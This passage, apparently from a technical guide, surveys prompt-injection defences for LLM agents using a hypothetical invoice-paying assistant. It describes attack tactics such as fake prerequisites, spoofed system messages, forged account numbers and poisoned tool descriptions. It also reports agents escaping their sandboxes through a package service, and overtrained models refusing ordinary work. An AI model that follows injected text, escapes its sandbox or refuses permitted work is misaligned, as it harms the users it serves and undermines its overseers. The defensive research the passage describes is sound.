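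A common tactic was to present the attacker's task as something the agent had to do before it could finish the user's. Sandwiching offers little protection against this, because reminding the model of the user's task also reminds it of the supposed prerequisite. Against StruQ, the attacking model usually made its text look like a system message. Against MELON, it wrote text that had a different effect in the second run. These tactics resemble the false claims of authority and approval that could mislead the accounts assistant about its rules.

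Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and feedback, including some classifiers' confidence scores. An attacker who emails a design firm gets much less feedback, although they could practise on their own copy of the assistant if they knew which model it used. The researchers also tested different defences in different ways, so the results in the table can't be used to rank them, but they do show that a low success rate against a fixed list of attacks is poor evidence of security. Automated attacks can also miss weaknesses. On a selected set of scenarios, the search method succeeded in 69 percent, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them.

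### Scoring an answer token by token

Meta-SecAlign labels a whole answer as good or bad, but a hijacked agent often does what the user wanted and what the attacker wanted in the same answer. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, therefore score every token. The model in training writes an answer to an attacked prompt $p_a$. A frozen copy of the original model then evaluates that answer as a response to the clean prompt $p_c$, which is the same except that it lacks the injection. Token $z_t$ receives the score

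$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z_t \mid p_c, z_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid p_a, z_{<t})$$

where $z_{<t}$ is the answer so far. If the injection prompted a token, the original model will usually find that token unlikely, so the score is negative and training makes it less likely. Tokens that belong to the user's task can keep a good score, even in the same sentence.

Peng and colleagues compared this with other training methods on Qwen3.6-27B. Their adaptive test used PISmith, a tool that trains a new attacking model for each target. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of ten attempts worked.

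| Training | PISmith attacks on text tasks | Fixed attacks on AgentDojo | Harmless AgentDojo tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 26.7% | 92.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 94.0% | 5.5% | 92.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with one score per answer | 61.2% | 0.7% | 82.5% |
| SecOPD | 9.0% | 4.7% | 90.7% |

SecOPD is a large improvement over Meta-SecAlign, and it was trained with simple, ready-made injections. This complicates Nasr and colleagues' argument that training against a fixed set of attacks fails and that developers need to generate new attacks during training.

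The adaptive test covered only text tasks, where a typical injection was an instruction to add a particular sentence. When He and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on SecOPD in AgentDojo, the stronger of two search methods succeeded on 30 percent of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 70 percent against the untrained model. Peng and colleagues expect that future attacks may break their model, and they do not claim to have solved prompt injection.

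SecOPD trains the model to respond as though the injection were absent, and a side effect is that the model's reasoning doesn't mention the attempt. If the accounts assistant used such a model, its builder could no longer search the model's reasoning for signs of an injection attempt by Kestrel.

### Why more training attacks can give a weaker agent

Developers commonly use an automated tool to attack a model, then retrain the model on the attacks that work. He et al. tested whether the tool that finds more working attacks is the better choice. They ran PISmith and an older tool, RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on 560 practice tasks. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75 percent of the tasks and collected 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39 percent and collected 4,282.

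The researchers retrained each model on each collection in two ways. In supervised training, the model learned to copy the actions it had taken when there was no attack. In reinforcement learning, it was rewarded for completing the user's task without doing the attacker's task. They tested the retrained models against three new attacks on 40 AgentDojo tasks. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack succeeded most often, and includes results for a third collection from the researchers' own tool, PIPETTE.

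| Model and retraining method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |

In three of the four setups, the agent trained on PISmith's larger collection was hijacked more often than the one trained on RL-Hammer's. The largest gap is in the first row, at 19 hijacked tasks compared with 11. In the other three rows, the gap is only one or two tasks out of 40, which could easily be chance. The rates are higher than they would be on ordinary tasks, because the researchers chose 40 tasks on which simple attacks had already hijacked the original Qwen3-4B.

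He and colleagues think PISmith's collection was less useful because it repeated a few techniques in different words. Both older tools encourage variety, but they measure it by wording or by the unpredictability of the text. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it could score well on such a measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. An agent retrained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist little besides that trick.

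To measure variety of technique, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, without details such as account numbers. An algorithm reduced the descriptions to a small set of basic techniques, $D$. Another model then rated, on a scale that they converted to run from 0 to 1, how fully those techniques explained a new attack $d$. PIPETTE uses this rating, $\mathrm{ES}(D, d)$, to give its attacking model an extra reward:

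$$r_{\text{cov}} = \Phi \cdot \big(1 - \mathrm{ES}(D, d)\big)$$

$\Phi$ is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, so the tool gets the most reward for a working attack of an unfamiliar kind. The researchers rebuild $D$ every 25 training steps, so a technique stops bringing much reward once the tool has found it.

The paper also rated how well each tool's collection explained a family of attacks that none of the tools had used. RL-Hammer's rating levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stopped rising early in training. PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. These results support lack of variety as an explanation, though the paper doesn't compare the ratings with human judgements or claim that lack of variety is the only cause. A large collection wasn't harmful in itself, since PIPETTE's was the largest on both models and produced the strongest agents.

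### PIPETTE's defence and its limits

PIPETTE also retrains the model with its own method. Before each action, the agent reasons through two checks: whether the latest tool result contains an instruction or tries to redirect the task, and whether every planned tool call serves a goal the user authorised. Like SecOPD, the training scores individual tokens. It compares each token's likelihood under a prompt that tells the model to ignore the injection with its likelihood under a prompt that tells the model to obey it.

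Fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5 percent of the time, on average, against each of the two small models. The researchers then gave two search methods about 250 attempts at each of the 40 difficult tasks. One method succeeded more often than the other.

| Model | Without PIPETTE | With PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | 10.0% |

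OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS-20B, one of its open models, on the instruction hierarchy, but the search still hijacked it on 37 of the 40 tasks. This is the clearest evidence here that such training may guarantee little against a persistent attacker.

PIPETTE's rates are the lowest in this comparison, but its attackers were weaker than they could have been. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote the attacks from general instructions that did not mention PIPETTE. In Nasr and colleagues' test of MELON, knowing the defense's design raised the attackers' success rate from 76 to 95 percent. PIPETTE also went through only one round of attack and retraining, so its developers don't know what weaknesses the retraining may have introduced. Each successful task changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points. Nobody has published results for PIPETTE on a leading commercial model.

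### What a builder can expect from a trained model

Most builders will choose a model that someone else has trained. For the accounts assistant, a model with good training of this kind is worth having because it will ignore most of the crude injections that arrive in an inbox, with little or no added delay. The better methods also only slightly reduce performance on ordinary tasks. Qwen3.6-27B completed 93.8 percent of harmless AgentDojo tasks before PIPETTE's training and 92.8 percent after it.

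Adding prompt-based defences to a model already trained to resist injected instructions may not help. Guo and colleagues found that measures such as repeating the higher-ranked instructions made the original GPT-5-Mini more resistant. After training, the same kinds of measures improved resistance less and reduced capability more, and some made the model both less resistant and less capable.

A builder should also check for overtraining, in which a model abandons legitimate work because some text looks suspicious. Invoices are a good test because they contain many harmless instructions, such as "pay within 14 days" or "quote this reference". An overtrained assistant might return an empty reply, stop after opening the email, or refuse any request that mentions a password. Guo and colleagues included exercises in which a request looked forbidden but was allowed. Without them, the model's score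 for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.95 to 0.83.

A low attack success rate can hide this problem, because an agent that gives up doesn't do the attacker's task either. In He and colleagues' tests, supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks cut the share of harmless tasks that Llama-3.1-8B completed from 40.2 to 15.5 percent. The builder therefore needs to know how often the assistant completes the user's task, both with and without an attack, and how often it is hijacked.

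A model can score well overall and still fail in strange ways. SecOPD raised Qwen3.6-27B's score on a mathematics test from 92.7 to 94.3 percent. But Peng and colleagues examined 46 problems that only the original model had solved, and in 20 of them the trained model had switched to an unrelated problem or garbled its final answer. A builder would find such errors only by reading the failed runs.

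If a vendor reports that its agent has faced thousands of successful attacks, the builder should ask how many different techniques those attacks used. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* also suggests asking how the agent performed against an attacker with hundreds of attempts, and how often it still finished its job.

Good answers would not show that the accounts assistant's rules will hold against a better attacker. The training also focuses on planted instructions, but some attacks contain none. PIPETTE's second check is whether a tool call serves a goal that the user authorised, and paying Oriel's invoice does. If a forged notice has changed Oriel's account number, the assistant could pass that check, ignore every instruction in the inbox and still send 1,850 euros to the attacker.

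## Fixing the plan before untrusted content is read

Even a well-trained model makes decisions with outsiders' text in its context. A plan-first agent, also called a *plan-then-execute* agent, avoids this when choosing its steps, because it chooses them before reading anything an outsider could have written.

### The payment run as a program

The accounts assistant's planner would receive the manager's request, the firm's rules and the tool descriptions. Asked to pay the invoices that came in this week, it might write this program:

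```python
for email in search_inbox("invoices received this week"):
    supplier = look_up(email.sender)
    amount = read(email, "total due in euros", number)
    if supplier is None:
        held.append(email)
    elif amount <= 1000 or ask_manager(supplier, amount) == "yes":
        pay(supplier.account, amount)
        send_email(supplier.address, "Payment sent.")
```

`look_up` returns the firm's own record of a supplier, and `read` extracts a value from an email's text. Kestrel isn't on the list, so the program sets its email aside. Brandt gets 420 euros. The program asks the manager about Oriel's 1,850 euros even if Oriel's email claims that the manager approved the invoice by phone, because no line of the program uses such a claim. Oriel doesn't get the client contact list, because the only message the program can send is two words long.

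A model still interpreted rules 1 and 2 when it wrote the conditions, and it could have made a mistake, such as leaving out the 1,000-euro limit. But it worked only from text that outsiders could not write, so nobody could cause that mistake by email. The firm can also inspect the program before it runs.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property *control-flow integrity*, a term from systems security. An agent has it if the agent can only follow a program that the user's instruction and other trusted information determined in advance. An email can still affect which branch of the program runs, as when an invoice for 990 euros takes a different branch from one for 1,850, but it cannot create a branch that the planner did not write.

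### One model plans, another reads

Invoice layouts vary between suppliers, so the `read` step needs a language model. If the planner read the emails itself and could then revise its program, they would be back in the context where it makes decisions. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text. The software stores the quarantined model's answers in named variables, and the privileged model refers to them by name without seeing their contents.

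An instruction in Kestrel's email could still hijack the quarantined model, but that model cannot pay anyone or send anything, so the worst it can do is return a wrong answer.

An attacker can cause harm without changing the plan if the quarantined model returns a wrong answer. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes an example that researchers at Google DeepMind used to show this flaw in the design. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and both the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. If an attacker can write to the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address. The privileged model's plan would then send the document to the attacker.

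### How CaMeL checks the values

The DeepMind researchers built CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", to close that gap. It handles Bob's document in four steps.

1. The privileged model turns the request into a program in a restricted version of Python: fetch the notes, extract the document's name, extract Bob's address, fetch the document, send it.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program piece by piece and makes all the tool calls itself. When it needs something from the notes, it calls the quarantined model, which has to return a value of a stated type, such as an email address.
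3. The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, they record where the value came from and who may read it. A value computed from the notes keeps the notes as a source.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their tags, and either allows or denies it. In Willison's account, a policy might let an email go to a known address and ask the user about an unknown one.

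The attacker's address would reach step 4 but fail the policy check there, because it came from the notes and was not one the user trusted. For the accounts assistant, a policy could require that the account number in any payment come from the supplier list. Even if the planner wrote a program that copied the number from the invoice, the interpreter would block the payment.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) reports that CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks with these protections, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. The design also improves privacy, because the company that hosts the privileged model sees only the user's request, and the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own machine.

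Peters-Gill and colleagues later extended AgentDojo to systems in which one agent gives tasks to others, and tested five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time with no defence and 0.2 percent of the time when each agent ran under CaMeL. The team switched off CaMeL's policies for these tests, so the drop came from fixing the control flow alone.

The same researchers also found an attack that succeeds even when every agent runs CaMeL. A user asks a coordinating agent to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database that holds the applicants' records, which the coordinator gets through a database agent. The instruction doesn't change either agent's program, but the coordinator puts the summary into the sentence that tells a notification agent what to do. The notification agent's planner treats that sentence as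 its user's request and adds a step that emails the applicants' details to the attacker.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values through separate channels, and no attack in the benchmark succeeded against it. Agents complete a smaller share of tasks with it, though the drop is smaller for stronger models. A firm that splits the accounts assistant into a paying agent and an emailing agent would need something similar, or Oriel's words could reach the second agent as instructions.

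CaMeL also depends on people to write and maintain its policies, and its developers do not claim to have solved prompt injection. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which describes an agent with a subset of CaMeL's policies, reports further weaknesses in CaMeL's defences and finds that builders must loosen the protection for some kinds of task.

### Adding steps to a plan, or checking steps against one

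A plan written in advance fails when the agent discovers it needs one more piece of information. *IPIGUARD* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that collects employees' hobbies from Slack messages and posts them on a company website. One employee, Eve, writes that her hobby is on her blog. The plan has no step for opening the blog, because nobody knew it would be needed.

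IPIGuard's plan is a graph. Each node is a tool call, and an arrow from one node to another means the second needs the first one's result. The planner fills in the arguments it knows and marks the rest as unknown. During the run, the agent follows the arrows, and a model fills in each missing argument from the results so far. The agent may add calls that only read data, such as opening a blog, but not calls that change anything, such as making a payment.

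An attack is harder to stop when the attacker wants a tool that the plan already includes. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the bill contains an instruction to send 1,000 dollars elsewhere. The plan includes a payment, so the attacker only needs the model to fill in the wrong account. IPIGuard handles this by prompting the model, before it fills in the arguments, to make a separate call for any instruction it has come across. The software doesn't run that call, but tells the model that it succeeded. The model then treats the instruction as dealt with and fills in the real payment correctly.

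With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, four kinds of fixed attack succeeded 0.69 percent of the time on average against the defended agent, compared with 13.16 percent against the undefended one. Without attacks, the defended agent completed 67.01 percent of tasks, almost the same as the undefended agent's 68.04 percent. It used a little over twice as many tokens. In a separate comparison, removing the extra reading steps cut the completion rate from 69.07 to 51.55 percent.

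These results are better evidence about added steps than about altered values. The model fills in the arguments after reading the untrusted text, and the fake call works only if that text contains an instruction for the model to set aside. It therefore doesn't protect against an invoice that simply states a false account number.

An and colleagues also treat read-only calls as safe, and say that visits to an attacker's website, which AgentDojo counts as successful attacks, have no real-world impact. But such a visit can leak data, because the web address itself can contain it. An agent that opens an address ending in the user's account number has sent the number to whoever runs the site. A builder who adopts this design should restrict the extra reads to sources that outsiders do not run.

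Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, leave the agent as it is and use the plan to check it. The agent reads emails and chooses its next step in the usual way. Separately, an isolated planner sees only the user's request and the tool definitions, and writes a set of acceptable tool calls. The system then compares each call the agent proposes with that set:

- If the tool and arguments match an entry exactly, the call runs.
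- If the tool is not in the set at all, the system blocks the call.
- If the tool is in the set but the arguments differ, a second model judges whether the difference is harmless.

Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on the 1,054 cases of InjecAgent, a benchmark of planted instructions. Attacks succeeded 72.8 percent of the time without PlanGuard and never with it, and PlanGuard wrongly blocked 1.49 percent of legitimate actions. The 72.8 percent figure is high partly because they had told the agent to obey any command in a tool's result, so that the model's own caution would not hide the effect of the defence.

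The second stage exists because exact matching is too strict. If the planner writes a date as "last_week" and the agent writes "lastweek", exact matching treats them as different arguments. With the matching rules alone, PlanGuard blocked 27 percent of legitimate actions in one half of the benchmark and 38 percent in the other. The second model reduced these rates to about 1 and 3 percent.

That second model is a judge with the weaknesses described in earlier sections. It doesn't read the emails, but it reads the proposed arguments and the agent's reasoning, both of which an email can influence. The test is a weak check of this model because few attacks are likely to have reached it. The rules alone stopped every attack, and InjecAgent has separate lists of tools for users' tasks and attackers' goals. Gong and Deng acknowledge that when a user writes "Pay the bill in the email", the planner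 can confirm that a payment is appropriate but can't know which account is right.

Because the reference plan is a set, it also doesn't record the order of calls or how many times each is made. An accounts assistant could pay Oriel before asking the manager, or pay Brandt twice, and still make only calls that are in the set.

### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Benchmarks can't rule out every attack. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) instead uses the proof checker Isabelle to prove results about plan-then-execute agents. The proofs assume the worst case, in which the attacker chooses which text the model treats as an instruction and when the model follows it.

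Noninterference, a traditional standard, requires that nothing an attacker receives depend on the user's private data. Useful agents often fail it. If Alice wants her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, an attacker can get the calendar by asking for a meeting. Dongol's framework, PlanTERS, therefore compares the agent with an imaginary *reference agent*, which follows the same plan under the same external checker but never obeys untrusted content.

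Take two runs, $t_1$ and $t_2$, in which the user's private data may differ. The agent leaks the difference if

$$\mathrm{Act}(t_1) = \mathrm{Act}(t_2) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Obs}(t_1) \neq \mathrm{Obs}(t_2)$$

where Act is what the attacker sent and Obs is what the attacker observed. The agent is *relatively secure* if the reference agent can leak every such difference too, possibly in response to a different email. Suppose the attacker's email isn't a meeting request but an instruction to send the calendar, and Alice's assistant obeys. This counts as secure, because a genuine request would have obtained the same calendar. If the email also obtains a password reset code, the assistant fails, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

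Dongol points out a weakness in the standard. A service might tell anyone whether their guess at a secret is right, and an injection could make it reveal the whole secret. An honest run reveals only whether one guess is right, yet the full disclosure counts as relatively secure because, for any two possible secrets, some guess would tell them apart. Dongol defines a stricter version that rejects this case.

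The main theorem is about a *fence*, a rule that makes the checker withdraw tools when the agent first reads untrusted content. If the fence covers every tool that an injection could call, and the agent never gets those tools back, then the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan is. This is because the checker silently denies each injected call, so the attacker sees no sign of it, and the agent otherwise behaves like the reference agent. The theorem assumes that each injection produces a single call, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing.

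In Dongol's examples, the agent has a tool for sending messages and loses it when the plan itself calls a lock, so the timing of that call matters.

| Lock | Order of steps | What an injected message can disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Read the email, read a secret, lock | The secret |
| Middle | Read the email, lock, read a secret | Anything already in the agent's memory, such as data from an earlier session |
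| Early | Lock, then read the email | Nothing |

PlanTERS adapts its standard from research on Spectre, an attack on processors that run instructions ahead of time. In a processor, a barrier just before the leaking code is enough to stop the leak. In a prompt injection, the injected text introduces the leaking call, and the model may make that call at any point after reading the text. The plan must therefore be locked before the model reads any untrusted content to leave no gap.

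An early lock doesn't suit the accounts assistant as it stands, because the assistant has to pay suppliers and write to them after reading their emails. Blocking those two tools would leave it unable to do its job. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent loses the same tools, so even an agent that can do nothing would meet that standard.

Approvals let an agent keep a tool after it has read untrusted content, but their protection depends on what exactly the user approves. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply, and the checker then permits the next message, whatever it says. An injected call can run first, send her private data and use up the approval, so her own reply never goes out. In the other example, Alice approves the exact text. An injected call can then send only that text, which the attacker would have received anyway.

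The second design still has a small leak. If the private data the injection tries to send happens to be identical to Alice's reply, the message goes out one step early, so an attacker who can time the agent learns that the two match. This leak is negligible for the accounts assistant. The manager's "yes" should cover only the payment of 1,850 euros to Oriel's listed account.

Restoring an agent's tools after it has read untrusted text is also risky. In another of Dongol's examples, an agent handles emails one at a time and regains its sending tool each time. If the first email is still in the context when the tool returns, the model can obey instructions in that email. The tool is safe to return only in a fresh session, where the model keeps nothing from earlier untrusted text.

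PlanTERS also shows a limit of tags like CaMeL's. Suppose a plan sends the attacker the number 1 if the quarantined model answers one way and 0 if it answers another. Both numbers are public, so the tag check passes, but an injection can make the answer depend on the user's private notes, so that the number reveals one bit of them. CaMeL has a strict mode that also tags values with the conditions that led to them, but Dongol has not modelled it.

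The proofs do not cover hijacking, in which an injection makes the agent act without revealing anything. A payment to Kestrel from the firm's account is a hijacking, so PlanTERS can help with rule 3 of the accounts assistant but not with rules 1 and 2. The proofs also exclude systems of several agents, mistakes by the planner, tools whose answers depend on the query (such as a search engine that the attacker runs), and agents that choose one step at a time. Nor do they cover a model that uses a secret or the checker's response to decide when to obey. Real agents often see that a call failed and try something else, so a builder who relies on the theorem should keep denials out of the model's context.

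### Wrong values, stored results and tool descriptions

An agent that follows a fixed plan can still pay the wrong account, as in Girrens and Wang's invoice example. To address this, their agent, SPA, rejects any plan that would pass untrusted data to an action that needs trusted data. They ran SPA with and without this check, using a small model, GPT-5.4-nano.

| Test | Check | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
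|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| AgentDojo | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Tasks split over several requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Tasks split over several requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The check reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half, because many ordinary tasks require an agent to act on what someone else wrote. It prevented few additional attacks because the fixed plan had already stopped almost all of them. The test mostly used injected instructions that call for extra steps, and the check would have had more attacks to stop if the test had used more forged values.

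The second half of the table concerns agents that keep results from one request to the next. Girrens and Wang describe a user who asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice and remember its details, and on Tuesday to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the agent shows Tuesday's planner the stored invoice, an instruction in the invoice can shape the new plan, even though the planner runs before the agent opens anything that day. SPA stores the invoice but shows the planner only a description, which an earlier planner wrote without seeing the contents. The agent fetches the stored invoice during execution, when it is still labeled untrusted.

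Hiding the stored contents from the planner reduces performance only slightly. With the check off, later plans retrieved the right stored result in 95.4 percent of the cases where one existed. Showing the planner the contents raised task completion from 62.5 to 65.9 percent and attack success from 0.3 to 0.6 percent. Girrens and Wang consider their attack a weak test of delayed injections, so the increase in attack success probably understates the risk. The accounts assistant's notes file raises the same problem, and the assistant's builder should treat loading the file as an untrusted read.

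The planner needs to read tool descriptions, so fixing the plan early doesn't protect against poisoned ones. In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that a poisoned description can add a step to the plan even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool. In their example, a user asks for a bank transfer. The description of an unrelated backup tool states that account information must first go to a certain email address, and the planner adds a step that sends it there with the ordinary email tool. A plan-first agent would then execute a plan that already contained the malicious step.

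The Tool-Guard defence consults the planner twice at each step, with a different group of tools each time, so a tool's description in one group cannot affect the choice of a tool in the other. All tools start in one group. Before any call runs, a model checks whether it fits the user's task and whether its arguments come from the request or from earlier results. If the call fails this check, its tool moves to the second group and the planner tries again. The tool stays available, but the suspect descriptions in the first group no longer influence how the planner uses it.

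On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, this defense cut the attack's success rate from 10.31 percent to zero in one test and to an average of 0.82 percent over five repeated runs. When an automated search rewrote the descriptions to get past the checks, the rate was 2.06 percent. The agent took about 3.7 times as long as an undefended one.

Isolation adds less security than the paper's title suggests. With GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 2.06 percent of the time both with the checks alone and with the full system, but the agent completed only 55.67 percent of harmless tasks with the checks alone, compared with 72.16 percent with the full system. Isolation thus mainly lets the agent recover after a check has stopped it. The checks again rely on a model's judgement. Their input excludes the tool descriptions, but one check's input includes earlier tool results, so an attacker who controlled both a description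 and an email might be able to mislead the model.

SPA has an optional mode that hides the tool descriptions. A model invents the tools that the request seems to need, the planner writes a plan with them, and the software then looks for installed tools that match. About three quarters of runs failed because the software found no match, and the agent completed only 14.1 percent of harmless AgentDojo tasks even without the check on values. A firm with six tools can more easily have its staff write the currency converter's description and stop the software from loading the developer's version.

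### When the next step depends on the email

An agent cannot plan for some requests until it has read the content they refer to. If the manager writes "deal with whatever is urgent in the inbox", the emails determine the task. A planner could allow every tool the assistant might need, but that plan would permit almost anything an attacker wanted.

IPIGuard permits extra reading in such cases but blocks extra actions. An and colleagues argue that users should avoid asking an agent to carry out whatever a document says, because an injected instruction then looks just like the task. This is sound advice, but it gives up one of the main reasons for having an agent. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who openly accept this loss and deliberately prevent their agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

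A builder can recover some of this flexibility by splitting the job into two steps. The assistant first reads the inbox without tools that can take actions, and gives the manager a list of what seems urgent. The manager then picks an item and writes a new request in their own words, and the planner works only from that request. The list may be misleading because outsiders' text influenced it, but the plan is based on the manager's instruction. If the manager just replies "do number three", however, the planner has to read the list to know what that means, so outsiders' text can influence the plan again.

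### Choosing a design

The choice depends mainly on how much of the task is known before the agent reads anything, and on whether the builder can change how the agent works.

| Design | What untrusted text can still affect | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Which planned branch runs, and any value that the policies let through | Varied requests, with staff who can write and maintain policies |
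| IPIGuard | Arguments that the model fills in, and extra read-only calls | Tasks that often need one more look-up |
| PlanGuard | The order and number of planned calls, and arguments that the second model accepts | An existing agent that the builder cannot restructure |
| SPA with its check on | Very little, but many legitimate tasks fail | Agents that keep results between requests, where a wrong action costs much more than a refusal |

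The success rates in this section can't show which design to choose, because the researchers used different models and benchmarks, and most of the attacks were fixed texts. It is more useful to mark on the earlier trace which of the model's choices each design would remove. A builder who uses PlanGuard should also assess its two stages separately, because the first is an external checker, while the second can let through a call that the first would have stopped.

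If the steps never vary, the agent doesn't need a planner. The design firm pays its suppliers the same way every week, so its staff could write and review the program once, then reuse it. A quarantined model would read each invoice and return a single number, the amount due. An attacker would have no planner to mislead, and the program would take every account number from the supplier list and ask for confirmation of every invoice above 1,000 euros. But the amount would still come from the email, so Oriel could send a bill for 990 euros of printing it never did, and the program would pay it.

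## Moving constraints into code outside the model

A program that staff write once suits a payment run that never varies. If the accounts assistant also has to handle requests the firm did not foresee, its model has to go back to choosing the steps, and the firm's rules need protection at each step. An external checker protects them without fixing the plan, by checking each call the model proposes.

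### The three rules as code

A checker can use the tool's name, its arguments, the state (what has happened so far) and the origin of the data. The firm's three rules need all of these.

```python
def check(call, state):
    if call.tool in ["search_inbox", "look_up", "ask_manager"]:
        return ALLOW

    if call.tool == "pay":
        supplier = supplier_list[call.recipient]      # rule 1
        if call.account != supplier.account:
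            return DENY
        amount = parse_euros(call.amount)             # rule 2
        total = state.paid_this_week(supplier) + amount
        if total > 1000 and not state.approved(supplier, amount):
            return DENY
        return ALLOW

    if call.tool == "send_email":                     # rule 3
        if any_outsider(call.to) and "client data" in call.labels:
            return DENY
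        return ALLOW

    return DENY

def run(call):
    try:
        if check(call, state) != ALLOW:
            return "Denied"
        state.record(call)
    except Exception:
        return "Denied"
    return tools[call.tool](call)
```

For rule 1, the checker compares both the recipient and the account number with the list that staff edit. If the recipient has no entry, the lookup raises an error, and `run` treats every error as a denial. `parse_euros` also raises an error if it gets a negative amount, another currency or text it can't read. The last line of `check` denies any tool the builder did not mention, so a newly installed currency converter can't run until someone writes a rule for it.

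Rule 2 needs state. This version counts everything the firm has paid a supplier that week, so if Oriel presents its 1,850 euros as two instalments of 925, the second needs approval. `state.approved` is true only if the manager has approved paying that supplier that amount through the question tool, and recording the payment uses up the approval.

The code records a payment before making it. If the bank then rejects the payment, the recorded total is too high and the assistant asks the manager too often, which is better than asking too rarely. `run` must also handle one call at a time. Otherwise the assistant could request both instalments at once, and the checker would compare each with a total that did not include the other. Palumbo and colleagues report a similar gap in FORGE, which may judge an action on an incomplete record if a tool starts several tasks in parallel.

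### No way around the checker

A checker protects only the routes that pass through it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident in which OpenAI was running agents in separate sandboxes for internal training and evaluation. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through a shared service that could send requests to the internet. They used this service to get out, compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, with no outside attacker directing them.

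The builder of the accounts assistant should therefore keep the bank's credentials only in the process that contains `run`. If the assistant also had a shell, or a browser logged in to the bank, it could pay Kestrel without calling the payment tool. FORGE wraps both the function that dispatches tool calls and the common libraries for web requests, so it can check a tool whose own code contacts a website. It can add a password to a web request once it has approved the request, so the agent never has to hold the password. A program that opens a raw network connection still bypasses FORGE's checks.

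### One payment, from email to refusal

Rule 3 in the code depends on *taint labels*, which mark data from untrusted sources and anything computed from it. Suppose an attacker has broken into Brandt Paper's mailbox and changed the account number on its 420-euro invoice. Brandt is a listed supplier and the amount is below the limit, but the code above would still refuse the payment because the account number differs from the one on the list. Taint labels would lead to the same refusal by tracking where the number came from, so they also work for values that the firm has no list of.

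| Step | Value | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The inbox search returns the invoice | The whole email | Untrusted |
| A quarantined model extracts the payment details | 420 euros and the attacker's account number | Both untrusted |
| The software looks up Brandt | Brandt's record in the supplier list | Trusted |
| The agent requests the payment | Name from the list; account number and amount from the invoice | Name trusted; account number and amount untrusted |
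| The checker applies its policy | The account number must be trusted; the amount need not be | Payment refused |

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the usual rule for combining labels. If the software computes $z$ from $x$ and $y$, then

$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y, \qquad T \sqcup U = U$$

where $\ell$ is a value's label, $T$ means trusted and $U$ means untrusted. One untrusted ingredient makes the result untrusted. The checker allows a call only if the label of every argument is at least as trusted as the policy requires. Labels for confidentiality work in the same way, so a text that draws on any client data counts as client data.

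Applied strictly, this rule would make even Brandt's record untrusted, because the software used the sender's name in an email to look it up. The firm can decide to trust the record anyway, since staff wrote every entry and the worst an email could do is make the software select the wrong supplier from the list. Researchers call such a deliberate exception *endorsement*.

A larger problem arises when one model reads everything, because nobody can yet tell which parts of its input influenced a particular output. Each output therefore has to carry the labels of the whole context. After the accounts assistant's first inbox search, every account number its model wrote would be labelled untrusted, including Brandt's correct one. After reading one client's email, the assistant could not write to any supplier. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion. Builders can avoid it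 by keeping untrusted text away from the planning model, as CaMeL does, or by checking whether each value also appears in a trusted record. For routine messages, the firm could add a tool that sends a fixed sentence, such as "Payment sent", to a listed address. This message would carry no client data because the model does not write it.

### Four checkers against the same attacks

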